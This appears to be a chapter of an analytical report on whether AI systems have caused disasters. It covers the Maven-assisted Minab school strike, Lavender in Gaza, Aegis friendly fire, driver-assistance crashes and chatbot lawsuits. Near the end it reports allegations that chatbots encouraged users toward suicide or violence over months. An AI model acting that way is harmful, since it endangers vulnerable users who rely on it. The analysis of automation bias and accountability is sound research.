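On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US forces had chosen the site because of intelligence that was years out of date and had planned the attack with the Maven Smart System. On the public evidence, the strike fails the malfunction test but probably passes the contribution test. If it does, a military AI disaster has already happened on the looser reading.

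### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post article republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, uses satellite images to trace how the building changed. A wall separated it from the base by 2015, it had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Amnesty International (2026) found people standing in front of the building in an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike. The school could also be found online, where it had a website and active social media accounts, according to a Reuters investigation that Military Times cites.

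At least one American, an intelligence analyst, did notice the changes and recorded remarks about them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. Bloomberg, which interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, reported this in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times in September. A US official told the news agency AP (2026) that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who develop targets did not know.

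The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the target database, and each entry has an organisation responsible for keeping it current. For the Minab site, that was probably either the agency itself or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the campaign. One person familiar with the process told the Post that the number of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts. The entry still described an IRGC facility in February 2026.

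According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff relied on seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images that old would date from about 2019, and a commercial image from the year before already showed the painted walls and the pitch. The military's images may have been less clear than the commercial one, or someone may have seen the playground and still mistaken the site for a naval base.

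### The planning and the missiles

In the last days of February, the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming air assault. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. They wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Gulf, was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review such a target in turn, and investigators found that confidence in the classification stayed high throughout.

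The Pentagon also had civilian harm mitigation teams, which map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team from ten to one. Nobody from the teams looked at the Minab site. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory, and officials told Bloomberg that planners had also decided not to involve them, so the cuts were only part of the reason. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that cuts there had stopped work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Staff already knew these lists were out of date.

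The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9.40 on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab began phoning parents, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10.45. Several witnesses quoted by Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, placed it later, between 11.16 and 11.20. One of them, the teacher Fooziyeh Zakeri, was in the yard with her preschool class when a missile hit the school steps. She said a second one hit the building less than a minute later.

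### How many people died

Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Within days of the strike, Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, and the number became a national symbol. Iran's footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing pins that read "#168".

On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab county lowered the official toll from 168 to 156. His count includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The condition of the bodies probably explains most of the difference. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said that about 40 per cent of them could not be identified at first, and investigators needed DNA tests for many victims. Officials may well have counted some people twice in the first total. Iran's mission to the United Nations was still using 168 in November,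 according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*.

### What Maven did in the campaign

Before Maven, commanders had to consult eight or nine separate systems to plan a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the new procedure at a Palantir conference in March (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Maven combines radar signals, images and intercepted communications on one display. A commander clicks on a target, and the software proposes which unit should attack it, with what weapon and from which direction. Since late 2024, the system has included Anthropic's Claude, which users can also use to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system processes the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.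 By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day.

Maven probably did not discover the Minab site. Former officers told Semafor that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas Central Command would have had a fixed naval base on a list compiled over decades (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

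The software may instead have moved the site up the list. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that after staff entered the site in Maven, it "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". The published wording does not specify whether the recommendation came from Maven's own ranking or from the staff using it. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets independently. Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear but also writes that the site was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately.

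Even if Maven did rank the site highly, the ranking may have been reasonable given that the database listed the site as an IRGC naval facility. A naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz was the kind of target the planners wanted to hit first.

### Who blames what

The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg said that many small failures caused the strike, rather than a single catastrophic decision. They listed outdated intelligence, hurried planning, the cuts in civilian protection and an overreliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and nobody has explained why.

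Palantir replied that supplying accurate data and spotting flaws in the intelligence were not its job, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor that the people who gather intelligence and build the target lists were to blame. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since comparing old and new satellite images, or a simple internet search, would have revealed the school. Officials told The New York Times the same month that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. But according to Futurism, the Times also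 reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame.

Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on what the staff did, because they worked on the inquiry and spoke six months later. But they are anonymous, and a command under investigation may benefit from putting some of the blame on a computer program. Early anonymous accounts also proved unreliable. In March one person told the Post that the military had identified the building as a factory, and another suggested the intended target might have been a nearby arms depot.

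The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Nobody disputes that the database was wrong or that people approved the target. If staff assumed that Maven was checking for outdated data when nobody had given it that task, then "people failed to check" and "people relied too much on AI" describe the same mistake.

In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day, the Hindustan Times reports. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission also said that the United States had not done all it could to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, responded that Iran was the only party to the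 conflict that had committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The finding that the United States did too little to verify the target does not show how much of the failure was due to software.

The Pentagon's findings might show this, but in late November it had still not released them, and Washington had not accepted responsibility, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.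 In September, officials told Bloomberg that the formal investigation had been nearly complete for months.

### Applying the definition

The lower official count of 156 deaths is well above the threshold of 100, and the strike was clearly a single event, because both missiles were aimed at one site in one attack.

The event must also be unintended. The UN mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, which means that the missiles did not stray from a neighbouring target. But no public evidence suggests that the people who approved the strike knew children were inside. They appear to have mistaken the school for part of a naval base, and an attack based on that kind of mistake counts as unintended. This is compatible with the mission's view that the failure was worse than negligence,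 because someone can be reckless about a result without wanting it. If the inquiry showed that the approving officers had known about the school, the strike would not be an AI disaster on either test.

On present evidence, the Minab strike does not meet the malfunction test, which requires the system's own error to be the main cause. Maven received false information about a building and passed it on. In the Minab case, staff seem to have read the display correctly, but the information on it was wrong. This differs from the invented ferry case, in which the officer misread an accurate display.

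Under a strict test, a system that helps put a school on a list of targets because its data is outdated has not malfunctioned. If a navigation app sends a driver towards a bridge that closed last year because the road authority never reported the closure, most people would blame the map and not the route-finding software. A test that counted Maven's error as an AI malfunction would have to count many civilian failures of this kind too. The answer would change if the Pentagon had bought Maven to detect outdated entries and it had missed this one. Palantir says that detecting them was not its responsibility, and the company seems to have added the feature only after the strike.

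The contribution test is met if the system, or people's reliance on it, was one substantial cause among several. According to the officials, staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence. Their account is direct evidence of contribution and, if accurate, describes a clear case of automation bias. The software also cut several hours of work on the target list to minutes, and Central Command seems to have used the saved time for more targets rather than more checking.

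Checking the sites would not have taken long. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a recent satellite image of a site with an old one and search for its name online. A thousand sites would then take 500 hours, or 25 hours per analyst for a team of 20. These figures are invented, but the military had far more than 20 analysts, so even a hurried staff could probably have checked every site if it had believed that nobody else was doing so.

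### Would it have happened without AI?

The strike might have happened without AI. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the facility had not already been on a target list, and cautioned against assuming that Maven was involved. The United States has previously bombed the wrong building because of outdated information, without using AI.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away, but its officers had estimated that building's position from street addresses and outdated maps. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that July that the databases for checking targets did not have the embassy's correct location, although it had moved there in 1996, and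 that no reviewer had caught the mistake. One intelligence officer had doubted that it was the right building and said so, but the strike went ahead. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

Both strikes hit exactly where the Americans had aimed. In both cases, the databases were wrong about who occupied the building, and one person's doubts never reached anyone who acted on them. The CIA had much less excuse in 1999, since the arms agency was the only target it proposed in the whole campaign. Human reviewers can therefore miss an error from an old map even when they aren't working through a thousand targets, which is strong evidence that a mistake like the one at Minab does not require AI.

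It is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference at Minab. People who never smoked also get lung cancer, but that doesn't clear cigarettes in the case of someone who smoked. What we would need to know is how much the reliance on Maven raised the chance that the error got through:

share of missed errors due to reliance = 1 − (miss rate without reliance ÷ miss rate with reliance)

Nobody has published how often Central Command staff miss outdated entries, either with such software or without it. If staff without it would miss half of these entries and staff who trust it miss 80 per cent, then reliance on the software accounts for three in eight of the missed entries, which would make it a substantial cause. If staff who trust it miss only 55 per cent, reliance accounts for one in eleven, and the case for calling Minab an AI disaster is weak.

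AI may also have affected the number of deaths by changing when the school was hit. State media announced at 10.15 that the country's schools were closing, about an hour before witnesses say the missiles hit, and parents were already collecting their children. If the missiles had struck late that afternoon or the next day, the building would probably have been empty or nearly empty. Without Maven's reported tenfold increase in first-day strikes, the planners might have left Minab for later.

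They might equally have kept it, because the IRGC's navy was a priority. The argument from timing is also a little too broad, since by its standard almost anything that sped up the campaign, including better fuel logistics, would count as a cause of the deaths. It is some evidence that the strike passes the contribution test, but not enough alone. The main reason to think the strike passes is that staff reportedly believed Maven was checking their data. The unpublished inquiry is so important because its interviews with staff could show who believed this and what they would otherwise have checked.

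### More AI to check the targets

Central Command officials blamed the accident partly on overreliance on AI, but the command responded by giving AI more to do. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

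The changes are more sensible than they sound. Albergotti argues convincingly that software could have found the school, and the changes give Maven a function that some staff wrongly thought it already had. Open-source information is especially valuable because it does not come from the database that was wrong.

The benefit depends on how people respond. Suppose that 20 entries on a list of 1,000 are out of date and that human reviewers catch half, leaving ten. If new software first catches 80 per cent of the errors and the reviewers stay as careful as before, only two remain. If the reviewers relax and catch just 10 per cent of what the software misses, between three and four remain, still far fewer than ten. But if the software catches only 40 per cent and the reviewers relax by the same amount, almost 11 remain, slightly more than without the software. On these assumptions, the software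 must catch at least 44 per cent of the errors to make up for the reviewers being less careful. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published the software's detection rate.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the school from today's target list, the old database entry will remain until someone changes it, and the school may reappear in the next plan. The 2019 analyst's remarks were similarly lost between systems.

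### Which premises the case supports

The Minab strike supports the premise about lethality. One false entry led to more than 150 deaths within minutes, which a false entry in a civilian property register could hardly do. But Maven did not need to control a weapon for this to happen, because its users had Tomahawk missiles and wanted a long list of targets.

The case does not support the premise about enemies who deceive and sabotage AI. Hegseth accused Iran in March of firing missiles from schools and hospitals, and Cooper told Congress that this school stood on an active cruise missile base. Those claims concern where Iran put its forces. There is no sign that anyone in Iran jammed Maven, fed it false data or disguised the school, which had brightly painted walls and advertised itself online.

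The premise that war pushes armed forces to field AI before it is ready fits better, although Maven was nine years old and the hurry was mostly in the planning. Some staff misunderstood what the software checked, which is some evidence that the Pentagon had expanded its use faster than it had trained people. This is probably the closest that Minab comes to the premise. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is different from an urgent decision in the middle of combat, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. An officer with a missile coming at the ship has no time to check the target again, whereas the United States chose the day it attacked Minab, and the building had been a school for about ten years.

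## Do militaries absorb AI failures as ordinary casualties of war?

News of the Minab strike spread around the world, but most mistakes in war kill only a few people and attract little attention. That lack of attention is the basis for the objection that no military accident will ever become known as the first AI disaster.

1. War already kills many people by mistake, without any help from AI.
2. When AI contributes to such a mistake, the army files the deaths under a category it already has, such as collateral damage or friendly fire.
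3. Outsiders then see one more tragedy of war and do not ask about the software.
4. Therefore the first AI disaster will not be a military one.

The conclusion that civilian AI will cause the first disaster holds only if "AI disaster" means an event that people recognise as one. Suppose that in 2027 a targeting program mistakes a wedding hall for a barracks, a missile kills 120 guests, and the army reports the deaths as collateral damage. If faulty software derails a passenger train two years later, newspapers may wrongly call the derailment the first AI disaster.

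The objection still matters to anyone who hopes a first disaster will serve as a warning, because people won't be frightened by a disaster they don't recognise.

### How armed forces classify and count the dead

Armed forces classify unintended deaths by who died and what the commander knew. Suppose a pilot destroys a rocket launcher beside a bus station and kills five passengers. If the commander expected about five deaths and reasonably judged them not excessive compared with the military advantage, the deaths are lawful collateral damage. If the "launcher" was really a bus, the strike was a targeting error, and its legality depends partly on how carefully the attackers checked the target. If the five were soldiers on the pilot's own side, they were killed by friendly fire. If the missile came loose on a training flight, the deaths were an accident, which the US military calls a mishap.

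None of these categories identifies the cause of the mistake. A wrong label from a recognition program and a misread map both produce a targeting error. The term "collateral damage" can also hide a mistake completely. If planning software estimates that a building holds five people when it holds fifty, the commander accepts five deaths and causes fifty, but a short report may describe them all as collateral damage.

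Militaries can record the wrong cause even for an accident far from any battle. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. According to *Machine Failing*, the Navy at first blamed the crew, and only later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. The Navy could say that the software had worked as designed, because it counted software as failing only if it didn't meet the written requirements.

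The rules for counting deaths also affect how many mistakes become visible. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) describes the Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress, which attributes all 153 deaths to three strikes in Yemen in April 2025. The military counts an incident only if it "more likely than not" harmed civilians. Under this rule, ten incidents that each had a 40 per cent chance of having killed a civilian would add nothing to the total, even though about four of them probably killed someone.

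The assessors relied on intelligence, images and public reports, without visiting the sites or interviewing anyone. Airwars estimated that the same campaign may have killed at least 258 civilians. The military was still assessing 15 other incidents. The total also leaves out about 120 people whom US forces killed in boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that year. The administration calls them traffickers for terrorist groups. NDTV's *US Military Operations Killed 153 Civilians, Wounded 243 In 2025* reports that the responsible command found no incident in which it probably harmed civilians.

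The Pentagon does eventually acknowledge some large losses, as it did more than a year after two of the three Yemen strikes, which killed 80 and 68 people. The objection is much stronger for small strikes than for one that kills a hundred people, which leaves too many witnesses and graves for an army to ignore. AI's part in a large strike is easier to overlook than the deaths. After the Minab strike, nobody doubted for long that children had died, but Maven's part is still in dispute.

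Secrecy can also delay attribution for years. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that the Dutch role in a 2015 air operation that killed at least 70 civilians in Iraq remained hidden until 2019.

### The American civilian-harm offices

In 2022 the United States began to build a system for learning from civilian deaths, called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. Its civilian-harm teams, which did not review the Minab site, sometimes argued against proposed strikes and helped investigate afterwards. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained other units and collected lessons. The plan also included a shared database. Without one, an investigator in one command may never learn that another has had the same kind of accident.

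Early in 2025 Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut the civilian-protection program's staff by 65 per cent, reduce it to a small office in Washington, or abolish it. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut and two asked to keep the whole program, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its staff and warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification". Hegseth made cuts anyway, and by the start of the Iran war the program's staff across the department had fallen from a little under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

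The Center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. When Airwars tried to report civilian deaths from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, the responsible command had no procedure for receiving the evidence, and the Pentagon referred Airwars to the Center. In May, Admiral Cooper knew of one active civilian casualty investigation in Iran, where his forces had used 13,629 munitions.

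The database was due to enter use on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped paying for it. In May 2026, the Pentagon's internal watchdog concluded that the department might no longer be following a civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires (DoD Inspector General, 2026). The system for learning from mistakes was still unfinished when the cuts came. Managers did not decide which offices were responsible for each of the plan's 133 actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. Nobody knows how many AI errors the system would have found.

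The Pentagon may partly reverse its cuts. In April 2026 its policy chief proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, and ProPublica's sources said the commanders supported him. The Center has also developed an AI assistant that summarises where civilians live and work. In one Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed for an assessment by 97 per cent. The assistant could give hurried staffs assessments they now do without, but an error in its data could also mislead the people who are supposed to catch errors in the target list.

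### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known case of an army reportedly tolerating an AI system's errors comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad (Abraham, 2024).

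Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with another militant. It then scored other Gazans from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled those militants. Officers chose the score above which someone became a potential target, so a lower cut-off produced a longer list. The army approved the general use of these lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct.

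If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. The true number could be higher, because it depends on who counts as a militant. One officer said the training data had included civil defence workers.

According to the officers, a person often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. This check would miss almost every man who had been wrongly marked. At that speed, staff could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending twenty minutes on each name would have taken about 12,300 hours, or six weeks for a staff of fifty. An army at war could have found fifty people to do this, so the short reviews reflected its priorities more than a physical limit.

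The army often attacked the men while they were at home with their families. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The officers were anonymous, and the army has not released records that would settle the matter. But its denial that it used AI to predict who was a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine that ranked people by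 their similarity to known militants and had helped to find targets in 2021.

### Can a predicted mistake be unintended?

If the officers' account is accurate, the army knew roughly how many innocent men it would mark, and knew this before it bombed any of them. One could argue that it therefore foresaw and accepted their deaths, so they would not count as an AI disaster.

But someone can foresee a number of deaths without foreseeing any particular one. A government that builds a long tunnel may know from experience that about three workers will die, yet each death is still an accident, because the engineers would stop work if they knew a beam was about to fall on someone. This suggests that a death in a single strike was unintended if the officer would have cancelled the strike after learning who the target really was, even if the overall error rate was predictable. If the officer would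 have gone ahead anyway, the death was intended.

The answer changes when the decision-maker knows that a single decision will kill an innocent person. If a commander knows that one of two houses contains a militant and the other a family, and bombs both to be sure of killing the militant, the family's deaths are not a mistake. Approving a list of 37,000 names with a 10 per cent error rate looks more like this than like the tunnel, because the errors are practically certain and a longer check would have found some of them. The approval may therefore be much more blameworthy than an ordinary accident. But the definition of a disaster applies to single events, and in each strike the officer may have believed that the target was a militant.

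The same reasoning affects whether the families' deaths count as unintended. When a strike kills a militant and the 15 relatives whose deaths an officer accepted, none of the deaths is unintended. If the man was not a militant, the officer accepted the relatives' deaths for an advantage that did not exist. If the officer would have called off the strike on learning this, all 16 deaths were unintended.

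By the officers' account, Lavender probably contributed to many unintended deaths. But a family home rarely holds a hundred people, so most of these strikes would be far below the threshold for an AI disaster. The strikes that exceeded it were apparently aimed at senior commanders, and those deaths count toward an AI disaster only if the army misidentified the target. No published account appears to identify a strike of that size on someone Lavender had marked by mistake.

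Even such a strike would pass the contribution test more easily than the malfunction test, because a system that its users know to be wrong about one name in ten is behaving as expected when it makes errors at that rate. Most of the blame would belong to the people who chose the cut-off and the length of the review.

### The jet that the *Gettysburg* shot down

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. Its crew mistook two returning American F/A-18 jets for enemy missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the officer on watch took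 almost five minutes to order a halt.

Well before anyone fired, the automated system that identifies friendly aircraft had been breaking down on and off, as had the data link that shares aircraft positions. The sailors on duty wrongly assumed that both were working. The captain decided to shoot, and investigators concluded that other information available to him should have stopped him. The *Gettysburg* uses Aegis, the same family of combat systems as the *Vincennes*, so the incident is a precedent for AI failure rather than an example of it. It was also far from a disaster, since nobody died and one jet was lost.

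The Navy released its findings almost a year later. In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge mistakes firmly enough, and poor cohesion among the ships, but did not mention software. But according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, senior officers told reporters that day that the identification problem had affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

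A researcher relying on the summary would record a training failure, but the Navy treated the software as a serious cause and paid to repair it. This is good evidence that a military can absorb a failure in public while learning from it internally. The Navy had unusually strong reasons to learn, because the victims were its own aircrew, who survived and were angry enough that their accounts reached social media. Barakat, who lost his arm at Barisha, had no comparable way to make the US military re-examine its software.

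### One injured pedestrian in San Francisco

Civilian authorities can react far more strongly to much less harm. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, so the car pulled over towards the kerb and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

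On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Two days later the company halted its driverless service nationwide, then recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

The department suspended Cruise's permits both for the injury and for allegedly withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging, so a more open company might have kept its permits. Civilians also don't treat every death as a scandal. Americans tolerate about 40,000 road deaths a year, most of which involve ordinary human error.

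The most important difference may be that anyone could see the Cruise car had no driver, while a missile fired on the advice of software looks like any other missile. The objection that militaries absorb AI failures as ordinary casualties is therefore stronger for decision-support systems than for autonomous weapons. If a drone known to choose its own targets killed a crowd, the first news reports would mention its autonomy. California's regulator could also stop the cars without Cruise's permission, whereas no outside body can suspend an army's targeting software.

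### Do tolerated failures lead to more deaths?

If armies do absorb their failures, they may leave faulty systems in service for longer, and this could make a disaster more likely. Suppose a targeting program has a hidden fault that causes one wrongful strike after another. Let s be the share of those strikes that kill at least a hundred people, and q the chance that investigators trace any smaller strike to the fault and have it corrected. Then

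chance of a disaster before the fault is corrected = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × q)

If one in fifty of a program's mistaken strikes is a disaster, and investigators recognise the program's fault in half of the smaller ones, the chance of a disaster before they recognise it is about 4 per cent. If they recognise it in only one in twenty, the chance rises to 29 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the army keeps using the program until someone corrects it. But the example shows how accepting small failures as ordinary casualties could lead to a large one.

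The history of the Patriot gives this argument some support. After a battery shot down the British Tornado in March 2003, the Patriots stayed in service, and another unit killed an American pilot ten days later. The two errors had different immediate causes, so correcting the first might not have prevented the second, though a general order to stop firing automatically might have.

The argument that militaries absorb failures as ordinary casualties is weaker when a fault harms their own personnel, as the Navy's repairs to Aegis show. The commanders Hegseth consulted also wanted to keep the civilian-harm staff, partly because attacking the wrong target wastes munitions. Militaries are most likely to accept a fault and leave it unfixed when it kills foreign civilians a few at a time.

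Withdrawing a faulty system can also lead to deaths. When Cruise withdrew its driverless cars, customers could take a taxi instead. But a Navy captain who switched off Aegis because of its software faults might have lost the ship, since the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by December 2024. Keeping a flawed air-defence system in service may well reduce the total number of deaths. Keeping flawed targeting software in use without a pause is much harder to defend when the targets are fixed buildings, as at Minab.

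## What serious harm has civilian AI caused so far?

As of early December 2026, AI does not appear to have been a substantial cause of any single civilian event that killed at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. Civilian AI has been involved in well over a hundred deaths, but they came one or a few at a time. Faulty automated decisions about welfare have cost governments billions over a period of years.

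### Deaths on the road

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD), and drivers must supervise both. Published counts of deaths involving these systems differ. The Dawn Project (2026), which campaigns against Tesla's software, counted 59 deaths and 3,069 crashes in the United States between 2021 and April 2026, using reports that carmakers must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Two websites with nearly identical names also draw on press coverage. Tesla Deaths' *Digital record of Tesla crashes resulting in death* listed 65 deaths with Autopilot active up to October 2025, including two that involved FSD. A year later, Tesla Death listed 104 for Autopilot and six for FSD.

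The sites behind the last two totals must classify some crashes differently, because their counts of all deaths in Tesla crashes, 772 and 795, differ by only 23. The gap between the totals is therefore not good evidence of a steep rise within a year. The number of known cases is still growing. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further cases in the federal filings.

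All of these totals can include deaths that the software did not cause. NHTSA's rule covers any reportable crash in which the system was on within the previous 30 seconds, and Tesla Deaths includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. For example, a drunk driver who dies after swerving into a Tesla on Autopilot would be counted.

The counts also miss some crashes. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems and Level 2 ADAS*. Federal investigators concluded in NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that nobody can be sure the data are complete. Teslas usually transmit crash data themselves, which may partly explain why the company accounts for 85 per cent of the reports, a figure from Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot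 Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*. According to the same article, Tesla has blacked out the crash description in 99.9 per cent of its filings, so the public can't tell an Autopilot crash from an FSD crash.

NHTSA also doesn't require carmakers to report how far their cars have driven. Senator Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal have asked the agency in a letter to change this (Senator Markey's office, 2026). If Tesla's systems had driven 5 billion miles while 59 people died, the rate would be about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the American average. At 20 billion miles, it would be a quarter of that. Tesla publishes its own comparison, but the senators object that it counts a crash only if FSD was on in the five seconds before it, and compares Teslas with a national fleet of much older cars.

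Espeland (2026) of NHTSA counted 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a car designed to drive itself without supervision had its self-driving system on, but made no claims about safety. Such a car can be in a fatal crash without causing it. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles that included an empty, stationary Waymo robotaxi, and killed a person in another car.

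The software's error is much clearer in a 2018 case. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The program detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it failed to predict her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

### Deaths alleged in lawsuits against chatbot makers

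By 7 November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product-liability suits against AI companies. Seven had been filed the day before, including four over suicides, according to Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. Eleven months later, OpenAI received 13 new complaints in two days (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety.

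The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths. A shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and the attack has led to 37 claims against OpenAI, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. In another suit, which involves no death, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped their case against her for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

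In December 2025, a group of attorneys general cited at least six deaths in a letter to AI companies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. A tally of publicly reported cases is now about 40, and nearly half are killings by someone who had used a chatbot. In some cases the chatbot allegedly encouraged the user for months, while in others the user had only looked up information.

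The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. The company denies that it caused his death and blames his misuse of the product. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines and some of the Tumbler Ridge families, wrote in May that courts were still working through the threshold legal questions. Its Tumbler Ridge complaints allege that OpenAI staff recognised the future shooter as a threat eight months before the attack and that the company's leaders chose not to tell the police. If so, the most serious failure in that case was a human decision.

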